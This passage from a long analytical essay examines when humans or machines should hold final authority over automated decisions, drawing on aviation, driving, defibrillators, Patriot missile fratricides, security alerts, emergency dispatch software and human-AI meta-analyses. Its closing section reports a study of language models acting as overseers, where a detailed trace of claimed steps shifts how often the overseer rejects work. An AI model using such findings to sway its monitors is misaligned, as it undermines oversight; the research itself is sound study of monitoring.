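where f_H′ = f_M − f_H. Here p is the base rate, m_H and m_M are the shares of harmful cases that the person and the machine miss, and f_H and f_M are their false positive rates. The left side is the harm from the additional cases that the person would miss, and the right side is the harm from the machine's additional false alarms.

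Suppose the phone network's classifier misses 5% of scams and flags 1% of honest calls, while a person who listened to every call would miss 20% of scams but flag only 0.1% of honest calls. If a missed scam does 20 units of harm and a flagged honest call does 10, the classifier does less harm than the person when more than about 2.9% of calls are scams. On a network where only one call in 1,000 is a scam, the person does about a seventh as much harm as the classifier. The better decision-maker can therefore differ from one phone line to another, even if neither one's error rates change.

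This comparison covers only accuracy. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, point out that speed may also matter, and cite work by Inagaki that adds a time limit for the response. Their example is an engine failure during take-off.

### The rejected take-off

If an engine fails during take-off before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, the pilot should reject the take-off and brake. Once the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should take off with the remaining power and make an emergency landing, because braking could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

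The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can have similar symptoms.

According to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2010), 44% of the take-offs that pilots rejected at high speed should not have been rejected. The figure had been 51% before the industry introduced a training aid, so training seems to have helped only slightly. Neither figure is an overall error rate, because both leave out the take-offs that pilots correctly continued after a failure.

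Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand the situation or can't decide whether an alert is genuine, and for costs that depend on when the wrong or late decision comes. He proved that, under the model's assumptions, the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot:

- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
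- When it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed, the computer should have authority.
- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10% of alerts are false. A machine that brakes after every alert causes 5 units of harm each time it stops the aircraft unnecessarily, so its expected loss is 0.5 units per alert. The pilot would recognise every false alert, but has a probability h of hesitating and braking too late, causing L units of harm. The pilot's expected loss is therefore h × L.

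Far below V1, plenty of runway is left, so L might be only 2, and the machine is better only if the pilot hesitates more than 25% of the time. Just below V1, a late stop could be catastrophic. If L is 100, the machine is better if the pilot hesitates more than 0.5% of the time. An unnecessary stop is also more dangerous at that speed, but even if its harm were 20 instead of 5, the threshold would rise only to 2%.

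This is a serious counterexample to the view that a person should always have the final say. The pilot is highly trained, legally responsible and free to disagree with the machine, and may well know things it doesn't. The argument for giving the pilot the final say still fails, because there is too little time.

Defenders of the pilot's authority can reply that NLR found 82% of rejected take-offs were not related to the engines, so a machine that recognised only engine failures would leave most of these decisions to the pilot. A machine that recognised more kinds of danger might give more false alarms.

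Conventional cockpit displays show a message such as "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out that this means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found experimentally that displaying the word "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki, decisions were still less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer. A pilot who obeys a one-word instruction within a second also isn't exercising much judgment, even though the pilot formally has final authority.

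If writing a rule in advance counts as having the final say, then almost every machine is under human final authority, and the term stops being useful. Somebody chose the threshold of every spam filter, for example. This is a problem for another reply, which is that people would still be in control if the computer applied the V1 rule, because people wrote the rule. The reply has some merit, since engineers can consider the rule for months and a pilot has two seconds.

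### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

A similar problem arises on the road when the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind doesn't react. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare these options for a computer that makes mistakes. Let s be the probability that it recognises the danger, b the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and r the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. If its two judgments fail independently, the probability of preventing an accident is

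with a warning: s × b × r

with automatic braking: s × b

Automatic braking is therefore at least as good at preventing these accidents, however unreliable the computer is. False alarms are equally likely under both arrangements, but they do more harm if the computer brakes, because a car behind may hit the one that stops for no reason.

Inagaki and Sheridan do not assign costs to these outcomes. If we add them, automatic braking has the lower expected loss when

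q × (1 − r) × C > (1 − q) × (B − W)

where q is the share of interventions in which the danger is real, C is the harm from an accident, B is the harm from needless braking and W is the harm from a needless warning. Suppose these harms are 500, 20 and 1, and 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The computer should brake if more than about 16% of its interventions are justified. If only half of the drivers respond, the figure falls to about 7%.

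Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms, but the delay is a bigger problem for a system that warns the driver than for one that brakes automatically, because only a warning has to leave the driver time to respond.

Drivers don't always want the arrangement that prevents the most accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. Under "hard protection", the computer briefly ignores the steering wheel. Under "soft protection", it makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can overrule the computer by pushing harder. In driving simulator experiments, people accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though hard protection prevented accidents better than a warning. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so real drivers might be less willing to accept either system.

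Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does something they failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb after a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would have done what the pilots forgot to do, helping them carry out their decision to climb without overruling them.

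### The defibrillator

A semi-automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed. If it detects a rhythm that a shock could correct, it charges and prompts the rescuer to press a button. Otherwise, the button does nothing. A shock therefore requires both the machine's detection and the rescuer's button press, so either the machine or the rescuer can prevent one.

On the usual scale, this arrangement counts as approval, but the scale leaves out the machine's power to refuse. Neither the machine nor the rescuer has final authority in every case, because either can block the shock.

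Dividing authority between the bystander and the defibrillator makes sense because each can detect something the other can't. An untrained bystander can't tell whether the heart has a rhythm that needs a shock, and the device usually can't tell whether another bystander is touching the patient. In 1997, the American Heart Association recommended a specificity above 99% for normal heart rhythms, which means a false positive rate below 1%, and a sensitivity above 90% for the most common shockable rhythm. The higher specificity target fits a device that must prevent a bystander from shocking a healthy heart.

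If the rescuer does nothing, the defibrillator gives no shock. Without CPR, the patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. Manufacturers also sell fully automatic models, which give the shock after a spoken warning. These prevent delays caused by a rescuer's hesitation, but they also remove the last check that nobody is touching the patient.

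The premises of the argument for a human role hold unusually well for the defibrillator. The rescuer has one question to answer and can answer it by looking, in a few seconds. But the rescuer has this role because designers relieved them of the much harder question about the heart rhythm.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

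In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had limited access to information from other units. Their training had focused more on recognising general threats than on identifying false alarms.

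People made the decision to fire, but they had little time and little information independent of the machine. They were formally free to hold fire, though they could have died as a result if the symbol on the screen had been correct.

In the F/A-18 case, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched once the launchers were ready. The officer seems to have expected another human decision before launch, but automatic mode did not require one.

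A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. Such a design might be necessary against a heavy missile attack, but the threat in 2003 was much lighter, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board noted that with so many opportunities to misidentify an aircraft, even a very unlikely failure could cause a tragedy. It called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

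That recommendation is sensible if the operators also get the information they need. Another approval button might have saved the F/A-18, but under the conditions the British inquiry described, it would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had already decided to fire.

### An alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert security system designed to detect guns in camera images flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched him but found no weapon. The system had apparently mistaken his crisp packet for a gun.

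According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security department quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal reported the matter to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. According to news reports, the principal had not realised that the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

If these accounts are right, the classifier made a mistake and the reviewers corrected it in time, but the police still came. The reviewers had authority over the alert but not over the response. Their decision could prevent harm only if it reached everyone who had received the alert, before any of them acted on it.

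Omnilert defended the system, saying it had worked as intended because it had passed a possible threat to people for verification. That may be true of the software, but the review did not work as an approval step, because the false alarm had already gone to someone who could start an armed response. The review was closer to a veto that one participant didn't know others had used. Sending the principal only confirmed alerts would have avoided this particular failure, but it would also have delayed alerts about real guns.

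### Who takes the blame

The person with the final say is often the first to be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a **moral crumple zone**. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, so a faulty machine can stay in use.

Elish's argument is strongest when an operator has responsibility without enough control. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls turning people from active controllers into passive monitors a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Inagaki and Sheridan likewise doubt that it is wise to blame an operator who had extremely little time to act for an accident merely because they had formal authority.

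Operators can still be responsible. A reviewer who has ten minutes, good information and a working stop button, and who approves a case without looking at it, deserves blame. Adequate time, information and control make a human's final say useful, and they also make it fair to hold the reviewer responsible. When these conditions are not met, responsibility should move to the people who chose the deadline, the display and the default.

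Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a system reached a result and assigning responsibility for it. A system that a person can only stop is relatively predictable. A person who contributes repeatedly has more influence on the outcome, but the result becomes harder to explain because there are more possible paths to it. When a live decision leaves time for only one response, it is easy to record who responded, which may make blame look clearer than it is.

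### What the law requires

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way such policies require. Green also argues that the policies shield agencies and vendors from accountability and make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms, because having a person involved seems to make the algorithms safe. Before the public reviews an agency's plans, he would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

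One reply to Green's criticism is that it treats very different arrangements alike. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to recognise that some human roles are more effective than others, and a defibrillator user has a narrow role that people can perform. Another reply is that no review in advance can stop a particular wrong decision, such as the shot at the Tornado. Neither reply refutes Green, since he asks for evidence and does not want to abolish oversight. His concern is probably more serious for live decisions than for the slower government decisions he mainly discusses, because a reviewer with one minute has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Experiments can measure how often reviewers do notice.

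The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The EDPS thinks an organisation whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were autonomous and design the oversight accordingly. This would prevent the organisation from treating a decision as human merely because an employee clicked "accept".

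Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

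Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether human oversight means approval or veto, and it sets no general default for when the human does not respond in time. The stop button it describes should bring the system to a halt in a safe state. This is reasonable for a factory machine, but a live phone call may have no safe state.

The EU has postponed these duties through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

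Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the systems discussed here. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, including weapons such as Patriot. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that prioritise emergency calls, but the entry on credit scoring excludes programs that detect financial fraud. A bank that lets a classifier stop payments may still have to consider Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Adding an employee who approves every decision would not help a customer whose payment the classifier had wrongly stopped, even though it might seem to solve the bank's legal problem.

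## The reviewer as a second fallible detector

A reviewer who approves every decision leaves the error rates unchanged. A reviewer who rejects some decisions can remove the classifier's errors, but can also overturn correct decisions. To find out which happens more often, an operator has to measure what share of true alerts and what share of false alerts the reviewer confirms.

In the earlier example, the phone network's classifier flagged 95 scams and 999 honest calls. Suppose a careful reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, while a credulous reviewer confirms 98% of the true alerts and 80% of the false ones. Both answer in time, and the network cuts off the calls they confirm as scams. As before, a missed scam does 20 units of harm and cutting off an honest call does 10.

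| | Scams cut off | Honest calls cut off | Precision | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off every flagged call | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 10,090 |
| Credulous reviewer | 93.1 | 799.2 | 10.4% | 8,130 |
| Careful reviewer | 85.5 | 199.8 | 30% | 2,288 |
| Cut off no calls | 0 | 0 | – | 2,000 |

The careful reviewer helps far more, despite letting more scams through. The odds show why:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alerts confirmed ÷ share of false alerts confirmed)

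The ratio in brackets is 4.5 for the careful reviewer and about 1.2 for the credulous one. A reviewer who confirms everything or decides by coin toss has a ratio of 1.

Even with the careful reviewer, the network does slightly more harm than if it never cut anyone off. Given the harm assigned to each kind of error, at least 1/3 of the confirmed calls would have to be scams, and the actual share is just below that. The reviewer would have to confirm no more than about 17% of the false alerts for the arrangement to be worthwhile.

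### The cases that never reach the reviewer

The classifier missed five scams, and neither reviewer can catch them because reviewers see only flagged calls. Even a perfect reviewer can't raise sensitivity above the classifier's 95%.

Suppose the careful reviewer instead listened to all 100,000 calls, with the same error rates, and the network cut off any call that either the reviewer or the classifier flagged. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would catch, on average, 4.5 of the five scams the classifier missed, but would also flag about 19,780 honest calls that the classifier had let through.

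The reviewer could demand more evidence before flagging a call. Under the model with two equal bell curves, this reviewer has a d′ of about 2.1. If the stricter standard lowered their false positive rate to 0.1%, they would flag only about 99 additional honest calls, but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the five scams. Watching every case is therefore worth little when harmful cases are very rare, unless the reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones much better than this.

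In some settings, a person hears every case, including those the classifier doesn't flag. An emergency dispatcher listens to each caller, and someone who answers the phone hears the whole conversation. These people can notice a danger that the classifier missed, provided they don't treat the lack of an alert as proof of safety.

### Why the errors overlap

Multiplying the two error rates can underestimate how many honest callers the network cuts off, because calls that mislead the classifier may also mislead the reviewer. The classifier's false alarms include the hospital that dials hundreds of numbers from one line, which may look suspicious to the reviewer too. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the 99,900 honest calls, and the careful reviewer wrongly suspects only 2% of honest calls in general. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that both will be wrong about 0.02% of honest calls,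 or 20 calls. But if the reviewer confirms 20% of the false alerts, as in the example, the network cuts off 200 honest callers, ten times the estimate.

The correct calculation is

share of honest calls cut off = classifier's false positive rate × share of its false alerts that the reviewer confirms

The operator can measure the second factor only on alerts from the classifier. A test on ordinary calls would make the reviewer look much better than they will be at the job.

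The classifier and the reviewer can make the same errors, either because the same features of a case mislead both or because knowing the classifier's decision changes the reviewer's.

### Fewer errors that are harder to see

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, isolated the effect of misleading features by hiding the classifier's decisions. They studied face recognition, in which a program scores the similarity of two photos and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. They collected false matches from four commercial programs, meaning pairs of photos that showed different people but passed the threshold.

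The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs of faces from one program, with no time limit. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. At a stricter threshold, the program wrongly matches a smaller share of pairs of different people.

| Program's false match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' d′ |
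|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% | 1.24 |

(The middle percentage follows from the signal detection figures that the researchers report.)

Reviewers caught most of the false matches at every threshold, but the share they missed more than doubled at the strictest one. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half", but in their own figures it fell from 91.5% to 79%.

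This is a **selection effect**. A stricter threshold removes the pairs that look only vaguely alike, leaving the reviewer with those that look more alike. The same thing can happen whenever a classifier improves, if the cases that are hard for it are also hard for people. Its remaining errors are then the hard cases, so the reviewer's success rate falls even though the reviewer is as good as before.

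A stricter match setting can leave far fewer errors after review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches. Suppose a program makes a million comparisons of different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would accept roughly 88 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and they would accept about two.

The argument for a reviewer is weaker at the stricter setting, where reviewers remove eight errors, compared with more than 900 at the looser one. They also reject correct matches. In the study, they recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. If the program also found 1,000 correct matches, reviewers with that success rate would reject about 330 of them to remove eight errors.

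The true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose the correct matches with the lowest scores. Volunteers may also have become too ready to answer "different" because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. But all the photos were of high quality, and a reviewer at a busy checkpoint has worse images and less time. Trained examiners would probably do better, but many organisations use untrained staff.

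How much reviewers helped also depended on the program. At the strictest setting, the share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between programs of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that organisations consider this when choosing a program. That is good advice, because the errors that matter are those that remain after review, and a slightly less accurate program could leave fewer of them if reviewers can easily spot its mistakes.

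### Following a wrong alert

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A person may act on a false alarm, or fail to act because the machine raised none. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe such apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer advice.

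Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured the effects of both false alarms and misses. Their 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key as quickly as possible when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

One group of students had no help. The other three had a computer voice that announced failures. For one group, the voice was always right. For another, it raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures. For the last, it missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

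| | Response time to a true alarm | Agreed with true alarms | Agreed with false alarms | Agreed with correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.41 s | 96% | – | 93% |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 93% | 35% | 92% |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 100% | – | 82% |

The students who knew their aid raised false alarms still followed 35% of those false alarms. Without an aid, students had a d′ of about 3.0. On the bell-curve model, an unbiased person with that ability would wrongly report a failure in about 6.5% of normal trials. So the false alarms seem to have led students to report many failures they would not have reported without the aid.

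### When false alarms destroy trust

The same group also took four times as long to respond to true alarms as the group whose aid was always right. Their responses took almost twice as long as those of the students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. The students who had received false alarms seem to have checked the gauge before responding. The false alarms slowed them down, but they still followed many wrong alerts.

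Joachim Meyer distinguishes between **compliance**, which is acting as if there is a danger when the machine raises an alarm, and **reliance**, which is acting as if there is none when the machine is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are right and reliance only on how often silence is right, and these rates can be very different. On the phone network, 91% of the alarms are wrong, but only five of the 98,906 calls that the classifier lets pass are scams, so a user should doubt an alarm but trust that a call without one is safe.

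Dixon and colleagues found that misses reduced only reliance, as the theory predicts, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid could have ignored the gauge while the voice was silent, because the aid never missed a failure. Yet their joystick error during these silences averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. One explanation is that people notice false alarms at once and conclude that the machine is unreliable in general.

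Each group had only eight students, and other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance somewhat. The experiment also differs from a phone network in an important way, because even with the aid that gave many false alarms, 56% of alarms were correct.

More recent evidence comes from road hazards, where people have even less time. In the first experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), the warnings missed some hazards but gave no false alarms. The second experiment added false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings whether the system's overall reliability was high or low. The paper contrasts this with earlier simulator studies, some of which found that drivers follow more reliable warnings more often, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found that false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored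 the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few dangers as possible. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

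A lower threshold can even lead to more misses. Suppose the phone network lowers its threshold until the classifier catches 98% of scams instead of 95%. With the same d′, its false alarms rise from 999 to about 2,760. If reviewers become so sceptical that they confirm only 80% of the true alerts instead of 90%, the system as a whole stops 78 scams instead of 86. The cost rule used earlier counts only the harm that each false alarm does to the caller. An operator should also count the harm of making reviewers less likely to believe the next alarm.

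Scepticism can also be reasonable. If 91% of alerts are false and the reviewer has no time to investigate, ignoring an alert will usually be correct. We can't tell from the number of ignored alerts alone whether the reviewers or the classifier should change.

### Missing what rarely happens

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They had people look for objects such as tools in cluttered, overlapping images, a task similar to screening luggage by X-ray.

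*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this also happens to experts working in a hospital. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

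The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. The research setting might explain some of it, because radiologists may look more carefully when they know they are in a study than they do in daily work.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same tendency in people trained to search luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are also more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards become rare.

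Much of the effect seems to come from people becoming less willing to say "yes", with little or no loss of ability. This is partly sensible, since the cost rule also requires stronger evidence when the base rate is low. It becomes a mistake when a miss is so harmful that people should act on weak evidence. Some misses are simple slips that people catch if they can correct their last answer, but a reviewer of live calls may not get that chance.

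Attention may matter more than either explanation allows. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and asked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, keeping reviewers engaged may help more than telling them to be less strict.

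A classifier can reduce the problem by making harmful cases less rare in the reviewer's work. On the phone network, scams make up 0.1% of all calls but 8.7% of flagged ones, which is still a low share. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. That figure may not carry over from finding tools in pictures to recognizing scams, but it makes the careful reviewer's 90% look optimistic.

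If the classifier becomes very accurate, its false alarms become rare. If 99% of alerts are true, a reviewer meant to rescue honest callers has to spot one false alert among 99 true ones, and may confirm it out of habit.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several methods that researchers have tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Of these, only occasional bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they made people readier to say "yes". An emergency service could run such bursts as exercises during quiet periods, but would have to decide whether the extra detections justified the extra false alarms.

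### Software that listens to emergency calls

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then explain how to give CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest on real calls in Copenhagen.

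The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 involved a confirmed cardiac arrest that the ambulance crew had not itself witnessed.

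| All calls | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the share of callers who received CPR instructions was similar, at 64.8% with the alert and 61.9% without it.

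A rough calculation from the two percentages puts the alerts' effect between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better, so this result does not prove that they were useless. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

Still, the alerts clearly had much less effect than they could have. The software flagged all 318 arrests, typically about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, but dispatchers still missed 22. At the other group's rate, they would have missed about 30 without alerts, so the alerts may have prevented about eight misses, and even that difference could be due to chance.

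An alert improves a decision only if the person would otherwise have been wrong, the alert arrives in time, and the person believes it. When the classifier and the reviewer tend to recognise the same cases, the first condition alone rules out most of the benefit. In Copenhagen, the software often alerted dispatchers to what they were about to conclude themselves.

The third condition was probably also a problem, because 82% of the alerts dispatchers saw were false. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a true alert from a false one. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

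The software may also not have been the better detector. It had higher sensitivity, but under the bell-curve model its d′ was about 3.0, compared with 3.4 for dispatchers. It caught more arrests because it had a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The bell-curve model may be inaccurate at such low false positive rates, but the comparison shows why sensitivity alone can't determine which detector we should trust.

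If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 additional full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Many people would accept that increase to give 54 patients a better chance. If the service accepts it too, it should tell dispatchers to follow the alerts or let the software start the response, because leaving the decision to each dispatcher produced neither the additional ambulances nor much of the benefit. Either change would mean giving up the dispatcher's final say over this step.

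*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that dispatchers still fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call. It also reports that services around the world have introduced dispatcher software, drones that deliver defibrillators and apps that alert nearby volunteers, with improved survival. The survival claim covers all these technologies together, so it is weak evidence that software alerts now change dispatchers' decisions.

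### Are people and machines better together?

The Copenhagen result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

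The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
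| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, giving the person the final say made results worse.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time in two different tasks. People trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

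In theory, a weaker second detector should never make results worse. If two detectors make independent errors and somebody combines their scores in the best possible way, then

combined d′ = √(d′ of the first² + d′ of the second²)

The phone network's classifier has a d′ of 3.97 and the careful reviewer has a d′ of about 2.1. Combining them gives a d′ of 4.5. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combination would catch about 92% of scams, compared with 81% for the classifier alone. This is a ceiling, because it requires the reviewer to score every call and assumes independent errors. But it suggests that the losses in the experiments came from how people combined their judgment with the AI's, and that a weak reviewer can still contribute.

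Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for newer, generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The similarity to the results of the earlier analysis, which people carried out, is reassuring.

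In the newer analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The results of the 2024 analysis leaned the same way, but only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The defibrillator described earlier divides the work this way. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Neither analysis can show that explanations or divided tasks caused the differences, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

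The experiments don't establish that organisations should remove the person whenever the AI is more accurate. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers identify it after seeing the results, while an operator may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. The higher of two measured scores may also be higher partly by luck. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks, where mistakes harmed nobody. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevented the few errors that are both catastrophic and permanent. But the operator should have evidence that they do, and the experiments give no reason to assume it.

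### Using a model as the reviewer

A second AI model can review decisions far faster than a person, which makes it an attractive substitute when there are only seconds to decide. But it also makes errors, and small changes in its input can alter its error rates.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five large language models as overseers of 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version that broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence of the error was always visible. No people took part as overseers, so the results don't show how a human reviewer would behave.

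The researchers varied the **trace**, an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken. Some overseers saw no trace, while others saw a detailed one stating that each requirement had been checked. The detailed trace made overseers less trusting, although one might expect it to make them gullible. When the customer reviews used as evidence did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4% to 0% and raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. The overseers' d′ changed little, so they had mainly become more willing to reject.

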